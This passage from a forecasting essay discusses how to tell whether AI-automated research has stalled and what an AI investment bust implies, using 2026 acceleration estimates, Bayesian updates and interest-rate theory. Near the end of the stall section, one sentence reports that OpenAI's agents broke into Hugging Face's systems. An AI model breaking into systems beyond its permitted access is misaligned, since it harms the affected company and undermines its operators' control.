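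### Long training runs

In the r = 1.4 column above, the tenth doubling takes 11 days. A company can't train a new model every 11 days if each training run takes three months. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that the "generation time", the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop, limits how explosive progress can be. In the simple model with r above 1, software reaches an infinite level within a finite time, but this is impossible if the generation time can't fall below some minimum.

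Progress could still be extremely fast. Suppose each generation takes three months, and the first three improve software by factors of 2, 4 and 16. After nine months, software would be 128 times better. Long training runs would cause a stall only if the improvement from one generation to the next also failed to grow. (The essay uses r for 1 + λ − β instead of λ/β. Both pass 1 at the same point, but otherwise they can differ.)

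Companies may also be able to avoid some of the waiting by improving a model repeatedly after its main training run, or by finding algorithms that reach the same ability with less training. Chan and colleagues don't know how far either approach could go. Someone who suspects that training time caused the stall should look at how much each new model improves on the last, as well as how often new models appear.

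### Shortages of money

AI companies pay for their research largely with money from investors, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, so their budgets depend on what investors expect. If investors pull out, the resulting shortage of compute can look from outside like the limit that Whitfill and Wu studied. But when the cause is a loss of funding, a researcher with a given amount of compute is as productive as before, and research can speed up again when funding returns.

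A credit shortage is therefore almost no evidence about whether an intelligence explosion is possible, because interest rates can rise whatever the value of r is. The exception is when investors leave because they have learned something about the research itself. That information should then change the forecaster's estimate, if the forecaster didn't already have it.

Money could also run short more slowly. Spending on AI research can't grow faster than the economy forever. If AI doesn't raise productivity enough to pay for ever larger research budgets, spending growth will have to slow even when credit is plentiful. Such a slowdown would suggest that AI is less useful to the economy than investors had hoped, and it could last much longer than a credit shortage.

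### Laws and agreements

Governments or companies could also slow down AI research on purpose. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could limit how much AI capabilities increase within a given period, or require safety measures before research continues. Forethought's essay on the dynamics of intelligence explosions adds that companies could pause at agreed levels of capability or ban certain kinds of self-improvement. Some slowdowns have little to do with safety. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

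A forecaster can learn almost nothing from a pause about what AI could do without it. If anything, governments are more likely to stop automated research when they think it is about to succeed. The forecaster should then ask how long the restriction will last and whether it covers every country and company that could carry on. A strict law in one country might delay advanced AI by only a few months if a foreign competitor is close behind. A permanently enforced worldwide ban could move a large share of the probability to "never", even though advanced AI remained technically possible.

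### From the cause to the update

Good evidence that r is below 1 should greatly lower the estimated probability of explosive progress. In Tadepalli's simulations, the chance of an explosion was 49% overall, 0% in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress, and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Someone who started at 49% and learned that efficiency was improving very slowly should give up most of that probability. They should be much more cautious about raising their probability that advanced AI will never arrive, because progress that is slowing down can still reach it.

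Often a forecaster won't be sure of the cause. They can work out a separate update for each plausible cause and average the results, weighted by how likely each cause is. Suppose someone who gave a 49% chance to an explosion being possible now thinks there is a 60% chance that the stall comes from a credit shortage and a 40% chance that it comes from a low r. They would stay at 49% if the cause is the credit shortage and drop to 5% if it is a low r, so their new estimate is (60% × 49%) + (40% × 5%), or about 31%.

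They should stay fairly uncertain about the cause. In a 2026 note for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, two economists who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* said that the evidence for any of the technical limits was not overwhelming. The length of each kind of stall is even less certain, so the durations in this table are rough judgements.

| Cause of the stall | How long it would probably last | What it is evidence about |
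|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns, with r below 1 | Indefinitely, unless researchers find a new approach | What is possible: strong evidence against explosive progress, weak evidence against slow progress |
| Too little compute for experiments | Years, until there are more chips or small tests become more reliable | Both: evidence against an explosion without more chips, but otherwise mainly about speed |
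| Tasks that AI can't do | Months to decades, depending on the tasks | Both: evidence against full automation with current methods, but weaker evidence about later ones |
| Too little data or checkable feedback | Years, and longer in fields with slow experiments | Mainly speed, and mostly in the fields affected |
| Long training runs | As long as large improvements require a new run | Speed: evidence against the most extreme explosions only |
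| Credit shortage | Perhaps a few years | Speed, with almost no evidence about what is possible |
| Law or agreement | As long as governments or companies enforce it | Speed, with almost no evidence about what is possible |

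## Checking whether a stall is real

To recognise a stall, a forecaster has to measure both how much of the research AI does and how fast AI is improving. If a company's researchers still do nearly everything themselves, slow progress there is no evidence about what automated research could achieve.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics, ranging from AI systems' scores on research tasks to the share of research spending that goes on compute. They warn that no metric tracks automation perfectly and that the metrics work best in combination. Headcount, for example, could fall or rise as a company automates its research. The company might need fewer researchers, but until the automation is complete each researcher may become more valuable, so it might hire more.

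### How much of the research AI does

The share of code that AI writes is one of the easiest figures to collect. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that at Anthropic it rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. But it can't pass 100%, so it will soon flatten whatever happens to the research.

It also counts code that nobody would have paid a person to write. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive with AI writing 90% of their code, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. A reader commenting on a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, considers a case where coding takes half of researchers' time and nothing else speeds up. Even instant coding could then only double their useful output. If a company's code output rises by much more than that, either much of the new code is of little use or AI is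 helping with the rest of the job too.

A better measure is the share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. At Anthropic, this share rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. It covers more than coding and still has plenty of room to rise, but a company could inflate it by splitting off more routine jobs for AI.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, gives a similar estimate of how often the company's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) finish a research task without human help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the software that runs finished models.

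OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. If researchers give better models harder work, the success rate can stay flat even while the models contribute more, which could be mistaken for a stall. Sorting tasks by length only partly solves this, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

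By October, OpenAI's agents were working 5.7 eight-hour days for every day a researcher worked, and the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. These figures measure effort, which can be spent on bad ideas. OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. Respondents must therefore find the agents very useful, but they also said that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's latest models, had come mostly from humans.

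### How fast AI is improving

None of these figures shows whether AI progress is speeding up. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that a single benchmark (a standard test of AI ability) is a poor guide because AI systems soon ace it. Scores then stop rising, and they can't be compared with scores on the harder test that replaces it. The research group Epoch AI avoids this problem with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic has its own version, which it also applies to models it hasn't released.

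The most thorough study of whether progress has sped up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks, from August to October, and held about 15 interviews with key employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

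The main public evidence is Anthropic's index, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, with its models already scoring close to the maximum, which could hide further progress. Conversely, if progress was unusually slow before October 2025, the acceleration would look too large.

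METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the speedup. If Anthropic's progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without that help. If progress is really only 1.3 times the old rate, AI's help adds about a quarter of the old rate, which is useful but far from an intelligence explosion.

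Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. The redactions are a reason to give METR's conclusion less weight than its eleven weeks of access would otherwise deserve. They give little reason to think the conclusion is too high, because METR had seen the redacted evidence and disclosed that its findings depended on it.

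OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. On its internal version of the index, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's estimate, which starts in late 2024, is 14 points a year. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, but the two estimates use different versions of the index and cover overlapping periods.

The choice of starting date can change the answer even more. When Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, it calculated the acceleration from two starting points. According to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, growth was 1.86 times as fast if the new trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it began with the next model, Opus 4.6.

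A large jump can also create a false stall afterwards. Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. At the old rate of about 15 points a year, that gain would have taken six months. Anthropic could have made no progress for the next four months and still been on its old trend.

### Progress that outsiders can't see

Someone who looked only at released models in 2026 could have missed much of the acceleration. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models are consistent with Mythos being a single leap and the rate of progress being otherwise unchanged. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.) METR's figures include three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. An earlier estimate, published with the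 model Haiku 5.5 and made without the newest models, was 1.7 rather than 1.9.

The gap between public and internal models may grow. Of the 25 researchers that Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to keep more of their most capable coding and research systems for internal use. Their most common reason was that a released model could help competitors. Ten also mentioned limited compute, since a company can't use the same chips to serve customers and to run its own research. A compute shortage could therefore slow public releases without slowing internal research.

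### How efficiently companies use compute

If compute for experiments is scarce, AI can still speed up research by choosing better experiments. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025), cited in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, AI systems sometimes beat human experts at predicting which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks. Mythos Preview also beat human researchers on most of the research decisions in the Anthropic comparison mentioned earlier.

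These results count against the view that AI can write code but has no research judgement. But picking the better of two ideas may be easier than deciding what a company with thousands of researchers should work on next. OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than AI at picking promising directions, although one doubted this would last.

If AI's choices lead to better algorithms, the compute needed to reach a given test score should fall faster than before. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose tracking this rate, but they point out that better data or larger training runs could have the same effect. The compute needed for a given score can also fall while the best achievable score stays the same.

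A simple count of experiments is less informative because it also depends on how much compute is available. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but that the company had also made more compute available. If the count falls during an investment bust, the most likely explanation will be a shortage of chips.

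### Researchers' own reports

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. This was double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because one person's speed isn't the same as the company's.

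People's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up may be unreliable. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved enormously since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. They could also understate the gains. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that people who get used to AI expect more of it, and may stop mentioning tasks that they no longer think of as part of their job. Self-reported gains might therefore fall only because people have got used to AI.

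Even if staff accurately report how much faster they work, AI progress would not speed up by the same factor. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. By that estimate, a true twelvefold gain should have more than doubled progress. METR's central figure is only a doubling, so the staff are probably overestimating their gains, or compute is limiting what they can do with them.

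### The readings for 2026

Together, these measurements show no stall. AI does much more of the research than it did in early 2026, and at Anthropic progress has very probably sped up. METR also looked for limits on algorithms, compute and data that would hold back progress over the next twelve months. It found no significant ones, but it wasn't confident, and its view had changed several times during the assessment. The evidence is weaker for the industry as a whole. The estimate of 1.4 for all developers and OpenAI's modest figures could also be explained by automation helping a little and one company having an exceptional year.

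Anthropic's public statements about the acceleration need careful reading. In August 2026 it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. Readers could easily have imagined a number much smaller than 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. One indicator in that version implied 1.97.

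On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company either observes such a speed-up or expects one. It said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. The statement is therefore partly a forecast, and someone checking for a stall shouldn't count it as another measurement alongside METR's.

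### The false alarm of 2025

People have already announced one stall that did not happen. For more than two years, many people had expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. When OpenAI released it in August 2025, it seemed only somewhat better than models the company had released a few months earlier. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that the "doomer narratives" of a rapid take-off had been wrong.

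Researchers who worried about AI mostly saw GPT-5 as on trend. METR estimated at the time that it could complete, half the time, software tasks that take a person about two and a quarter hours, up from about an hour and a half for o3, which OpenAI had released in April. That increase roughly matched METR's earlier trend. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed in the weeks after GPT-5's release, 20 still named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks.

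The index supported the second reading. Epoch AI later found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. GPT-5 looked like a small step partly because OpenAI had released several models since GPT-4, each with some of the improvement.

The sceptics also drew a conclusion about automated research from GPT-5, a model that people had built. Hardly any AI research was automated when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Even in March 2026, AI was completing only 1% of Anthropic's research and development with high-level supervision. GPT-5 might have been some evidence that AI was improving too slowly to automate research soon, but it couldn't show what would happen once AI did the research.

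Worried researchers didn't foresee 2026 very well either. In April, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called recent progress "surprisingly slow" but expected much larger gains to follow (The Decoder, *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*). Zvi writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The faster trend METR measured began in October 2025, about two months after people had declared a stall, though METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part at first.

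Some people have since changed their minds, including Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In a November essay, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Mathematics, like AI research, gives fast, checkable feedback, so this progress supports his forecast for AI research better than his forecast for every field.

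### When to call a stall

Measurement noise sets a minimum waiting time. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty range of about 151.5 to 158.4, almost 7 points wide. At the old rate of about 15 points a year, models gain 4 points in three months. At twice that rate they gain 7 or 8. The difference is smaller than the uncertainty about a single model, so three months of data isn't enough to distinguish a stall from a doubling. After six months the two rates differ by about 7 points, and after a year by 15, which is easy to detect.

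A forecaster should therefore call a stall only after about twelve months in which all of these hold:

- AI does at least a quarter of the research with only high-level supervision, and its share is still rising.
- Capabilities improve no faster than they did before October 2025, on tests that the models haven't saturated.
- The comparison includes unreleased models from at least two leading companies.

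These thresholds are a rule of thumb, and someone with inside access could reasonably act sooner. The table applies the rule to some patterns that are easy to confuse with a stall.

| What the measurements show | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No major release for six months, or one disappointing model | A pause in releases | Leave the estimate alone |
| Scores stuck near the maximum on old tests but rising on harder ones | Saturated tests | Use the harder tests |
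| Public models barely improving while companies use far more AI internally | Perhaps hidden progress | Wait for an assessment with inside access |
| All three conditions met for six months | A possible stall | Make a small update and look for the cause |
| All three conditions met for twelve months | A stall | Update according to the cause |
| Progress steady at twice the old rate for a year while AI's share of research climbs well above a quarter | Useful automation, but no explosion so far | Lower the chance of an intelligence explosion |
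| AI's share of research flat for a year | Work that AI can't yet do | Move full automation later, but keep most of the chance of an explosion once it arrives |

Companies may also slow down on purpose. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. OpenAI had already paused some of its training work after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. If progress slows in 2027, a forecaster should first check how much compute and staff time the companies have moved away from making models more capable, because a deliberate slowdown could also meet all three conditions.

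## How much an investment bust says about AI

A crash in AI shares is much easier to notice than a slowdown inside a laboratory, so it may be the first event that makes people revise their estimates. But it is less direct evidence, because share prices depend on expected earnings, interest rates and how nervous investors are, which only partly reflect what AI can do.

Investment is an input to AI progress because it pays for chips, electricity and staff. It can also be a signal about AI progress, because investors may take their money out after learning something about the technology. A credit shortage takes away an input but, as explained earlier, is almost no evidence about what AI can do. If customers leave because a product doesn't work, their departure is a signal even if a rich owner keeps paying for the research.

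An investment bust can delay advanced AI by reducing funding, and the reasons behind it may also be evidence about how close advanced AI is. A forecaster who confuses these effects may count the bust twice, or treat a rise in interest rates as evidence about AI. To separate them, the forecaster can estimate the chance that advanced AI would arrive within ten years if funding continued. Losing the funding doesn't change that estimate, but learning why investors left might. The delay from reduced funding is a separate update.

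### Bayes' rule and an example

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. It is simplest with odds, which are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 40% is the same as odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't change the probability of the hypothesis.

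Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a 40% chance that advanced AI would arrive within ten years if funding continued. They think a bust has a 50% chance of happening if this claim is true and a 70% chance if it is false. Their initial odds are 40/60, or 0.67, and the likelihood ratio is 50/70, or 0.71. After a bust, their new odds are 0.67 × 0.71, or 0.48. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 0.48/1.48, or 32%.

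That update applies to someone who knows only that a bust has happened. If they then learn that it began with a rise in interest rates unrelated to AI, they should return to 40%, because such a bust is equally likely whether or not advanced AI is on its way. Suppose instead that the bust came after thousands of companies tried to use AI agents for office work, found that the agents couldn't do it, and cancelled their contracts. If that kind of bust has a 20% chance when the hypothesis is true and a 60% chance when it is false, the estimate falls from 40% to 18%.

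| What the forecaster knows | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A bust happened, cause unknown | 0.71 | 32% |
| The cause had nothing to do with AI | 1 | 40% |
| It followed a clear product failure | 0.33 | 18% |

Someone who thinks the bust is equally likely to have come from an unrelated cause or a product failure can average the two results, as with the causes of a stall, and get 29%.

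Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the AI arrives. Before the bust, a 40% chance of arrival in the next ten years contributes 4 percentage points to the eventual risk. That contribution falls to 3.2 points if the estimated chance of arrival in that period drops to 32%, or to 1.8 points if it drops to 18%. As in the earlier examples, much of the risk removed from the next ten years moves to later decades.

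### Crashes after steep price rises

The ratio of 0.71 assumes that a bust is quite likely even if advanced AI is close. The history of share prices supports that assumption. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017), in *Bubbles for Fama*, found 40 cases since 1928 in which a US industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them the shares then crashed, falling by 40% or more at some point in the following two years.

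Industries that rose more steeply were more likely to crash. Of the 15 that rose by 150% or more, 12 crashed. The pattern was similar, though weaker, in other countries.

| Rise over two years | US industries that then crashed | Sectors in other countries that then crashed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |
| Average for any two-year period | 14% | 24% |

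An event that was likely all along can't be strong evidence. Suppose the forecaster who starts at 40% thinks a bust is 80% likely. Even if a bust were certain in every future without advanced AI, those futures would account for only 60 of the 80 percentage points. The other 20 have to come from futures with advanced AI, so the estimate after a bust can't be lower than 20/80, or 25%. If the forecaster had thought a bust was only 14% likely, the estimate could in principle fall to zero.

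Greenwood and colleagues also tested whether factors other than the price rise helped predict a crash. Growth in an industry's sales didn't help in the United States, but it had some predictive power abroad. Crashes were more likely when prices had become more volatile, when companies had issued many new shares, when the rise had been abrupt and when the newest firms had gained the most. These factors mostly reflect how people were trading and raising money, and an industry with a working product can have all of them.

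The crashes also came at unpredictable times. In the 21 US cases, an industry's prices peaked on average about six months after they had first doubled, and rose another 30% in between. A forecaster therefore shouldn't assume that investors discovered something important about AI in the week prices fell.

The study counts software, computer hardware, electronic equipment and measuring equipment as separate cases in the late 1990s, although they were part of one boom. It also didn't record whether the technology behind each boom went on to succeed, so it can't supply the likelihood ratio directly. But it does show that someone who thinks a bust is unlikely if AI succeeds would need a reason to expect AI shares to behave differently from most shares that have risen so fast.

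### What happened to earlier technologies

The crashes in the study include those of carmakers, chemical companies and electrical equipment makers in the late 1920s, and of software and computer hardware companies at the end of the 1990s. Those crashes did not show that the technologies were unimportant.

The British railway boom of the 1840s is an older example. Railway shares lost roughly two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. But the companies had laid thousands of miles of track, and passenger journeys rose from about 70 million in 1850 to more than 300 million in 1870.

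The dot-com bust was about as severe. The Nasdaq, an American share index dominated by technology companies, fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Internet use still grew, from about half of American adults in 2000 to more than 80% by 2015. Many of the companies that had built the telecoms networks went bankrupt (Croucher 2026, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*), but demand eventually grew enough to use the networks.

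These examples are a biased sample, because people remember the technologies that recovered. AI itself provides a counterexample. In the 1980s, companies spent heavily on "expert systems", programs that followed rules written by human specialists, and on special computers to run them. The market for those computers collapsed in 1987. People who took the bust as evidence against expert systems were right, because the systems had proved expensive to maintain and prone to error, and most of the later progress in AI came from different methods.

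AI could also become as common as email without ever becoming advanced. Railways and the internet didn't have to reach any particular level of ability to succeed. So their history is good evidence that a useful technology can survive a bust, but weaker evidence about whether AI will reach a threshold that no technology has reached before.

### Profits and capability

The value of a company's shares depends on the profits investors expect it to make. The risk of catastrophe depends on what AI systems can do, what they try to do and who controls them. Share values and risk often rise together, since a more capable system is usually worth more, but either can change without the other.

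High profits don't require transformative AI. In *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi point out that AI companies could earn a great deal by doing workers' jobs at slightly lower cost, without much effect on economic growth. A fall in those profits would then be no reason to think transformative AI had become less likely.

Highly capable AI could also make very little money for its developers. Suppose a company spends $10 billion developing a model that can do an engineer's job, and plans to charge $50,000 a year for each copy. Within six months, four competitors have equally good models, including one that anyone can download. Competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running the model, say $2,000 a year. The company can't recover its $10 billion and its shareholders lose their money, but customers can now get an engineer's work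 done for $2,000 a year.

That bust would leave the danger in place and might increase it. Far more people could afford the model, including people who want to build weapons, and nobody could withdraw the downloadable version or monitor what its users did with it. The bust might also be slightly more likely if advanced AI is close, since it requires several companies to have very capable models. If it were 1.2 times as likely in that case, the forecaster's estimate would rise from 40% to 44%.

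Technical progress could hurt investors in other ways. Croucher notes that a shift to more efficient models would reduce the need for data centres and so hurt those who had financed them. The European Central Bank has warned that a debt-funded boom can end in overbuilding and losses for lenders even if AI transforms the economy. Mint reported in September 2026 that some investors worry AI will prove as capable as its supporters expect but deeply dangerous. If they sold their shares for that reason, a forecaster would be wrong to find the fall in prices reassuring, because it would reflect concern about the danger of AI.

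Companies' spending plans are better evidence than their share prices, because the people who make the plans know about unreleased models and customers' orders. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses the plans to estimate what those people expect. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle made $381 billion of capital investments in 2025 and were expected to make about $755 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is about 2.4% of US economic output, compared with roughly 1.5% at the peak of the telecoms boom. Wachter and Wachter calculate that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7 for the investment they project for 2027 to break even.

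So if these companies cut their plans sharply, well-informed people may have lowered their expectations. But the calculation assumes that companies can always raise the money for a worthwhile project. In a bust many can't, and they may cut their spending without changing their minds about AI. Even the largest firms now face this constraint. According to the European Central Bank, most of the big American cloud companies spent more cash in 2026 than their operations brought in. A cut by a company that still has plenty of cash is therefore stronger evidence of lowered expectations than a cut by one whose lenders have refused to renew its loans.

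### What interest rates can reveal

The best argument for taking markets seriously concerns interest rates more than share prices. Thousands of investors with their own money at stake look for anything that will affect future prices, and bond prices combine what they know. If AI were about to transform or end the world, some of them should have noticed.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, explain why either outcome should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now. So do people who expect to be dead. If everyone saves less, borrowers have to offer more interest. In the simplest version of the theory:

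real interest rate = ρ + m + γg

- ρ (rho) is people's impatience, or how much they prefer having something now to having it later.
- m is the yearly probability of extinction.
- g is the expected growth rate of consumption.
- γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists often use a number between 1 and 3.

By Chow and colleagues' definition, transformative AI that goes well makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. If γ is 1, raising growth from 2% to 30% would add 28 percentage points to the interest rate.

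Rates are nowhere near that high. On 23 November 2026 the real yield on US government bonds was 2.78% for ten years and 3.19% for thirty, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), an article on the German site aktiencheck.de. The ten-year yield was higher in January 2000, at 4.41%. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center podcast recorded in March, Halperin said rates were the highest in 20 to 25 years but far below what they would be if investors shared the expectations about AI common in San Francisco. When he and his co-authors first made the argument, they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong.

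Suppose buyers of a bond that pays out in ten years think there is a 40% chance that money will be useless by then, because everyone will be either dead or too rich to need it. They will pay 40% less for the bond, which raises its yield by about 5 percentage points a year. Today's ten-year yield is too low to include that increase. But a 10% chance would raise the yield by only about 1 point, which is harder to rule out.

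A one-percentage-point effect on real rates is hard to detect because other forces move them by as much. The ten-year real yield rose by about one point in the year to November 2026. *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) reports that investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates, and that a November bond auction had the highest real yield since 2002. Robertson (2026), in *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links an earlier part of the rise to heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies. Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through investors' expectations of faster growth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026).

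Economists have also studied how yields move when new AI models come out, and the results don't fit the theory well. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at 30 major releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to expect general AI sooner. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, found much the same for the long-run real interest rate. Their estimates of that rate rose by about one percentage point after 2020, but fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the days around AI releases.

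If good news about AI lowers interest rates, the theory must be missing something or investors must be drawing a surprising conclusion. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several possibilities:

- The new models made investors expect slower growth in consumption, or made them less worried about extinction.
- AI's profits will go mainly to wealthy people, who save more of their income and buy more bonds.
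- A richer economy will pay more tax, which makes government bonds safer.

Their data can't show which is right. To complicate matters, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fall around releases of models that companies keep on their own computers but rise around releases of models that anyone can download.

Economic models also differ on how far interest rates should rise. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect their share of AI's future income to depend on their wealth when AI arrives. One-year interest rates in that model reach 10% to 16%, compared with about 3% otherwise. In Wachter and Wachter's model, expected long-run growth is around 7% a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point because growth is so uncertain that people want safe bonds in case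 the boom doesn't come.

Even if the theory worked perfectly, bond prices couldn't show whether investors expect extinction or unlimited wealth. Both would make a bond's future payments worthless to its owner, so Andrews and Farboodi conclude that they have identical effects on prices. Low real rates are therefore a reason to doubt that explosive growth or extinction is nearly certain within a decade or two, but they are very weak evidence about whether the risk of catastrophe is 2% or 10%.

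A forecaster who accepts this argument should have allowed for it before any bust, because interest rates were too low to fit with explosive growth even while AI shares were rising. During a bust, a fall in long-term real yields could mean that investors expect less upheaval from AI. But yields also tend to fall in ordinary recessions, so the forecaster would first have to rule out a recession as the cause.

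### Betting on catastrophe

Share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates because higher expected growth can offset the risk of extinction. Suppose investors want a return of 8% a year and expect a company's profits to grow by 3% a year forever. Its shares are worth 20 times its yearly profits, since 1/(8% − 3%) = 20. If investors instead expect 8% growth and a 5% chance of extinction each year, the shares are still worth 20 times profits, since 1/(8% + 5% − 8%) = 20. Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI risk, makes a similar point. His own valuation, which allows for catastrophe, is 20 times expected profits, the same as the actual price of the main US share index.

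The economist Tyler Cowen thinks people who expect a catastrophe should still bet on it. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he suggests they spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which pay out if share prices fall far enough. He suspects that few do because, deep down, they don't believe things will get that bad. If he is right, we should give less weight to p(doom) estimates and more to calm markets.

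The usual reply is that nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die. The journalist Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes, adds that he expects AI to boost the economy enormously in most cases, so betting against shares would usually lose money. Cowen answers that investors can hold shares and also buy a few put options, and that most bad outcomes would include a frightening period when the options paid out before anyone died. Some worriers object that AI systems could already control all the infrastructure by the time anyone noticed a problem. Cowen asks in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026) how they can see the danger so clearly now if the evidence will never persuade other investors. Much the same question appears on the blog Strange Loop Canon.

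Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance over the next ten years may have little to gain from betting on a market crash. Suppose a put option costs $5,000 a year and pays $100,000 if the market crashes, which is a fair price if ordinary crashes have a 5% chance each year. If this person thinks half of all catastrophes would be preceded by a visible crisis that crashed the market, they should add about 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a payout. That raises their expected payout to $5,500, for a profit of $500. If the seller charges even 10% more than the fair price, as sellers of crash insurance often do, the profit disappears.

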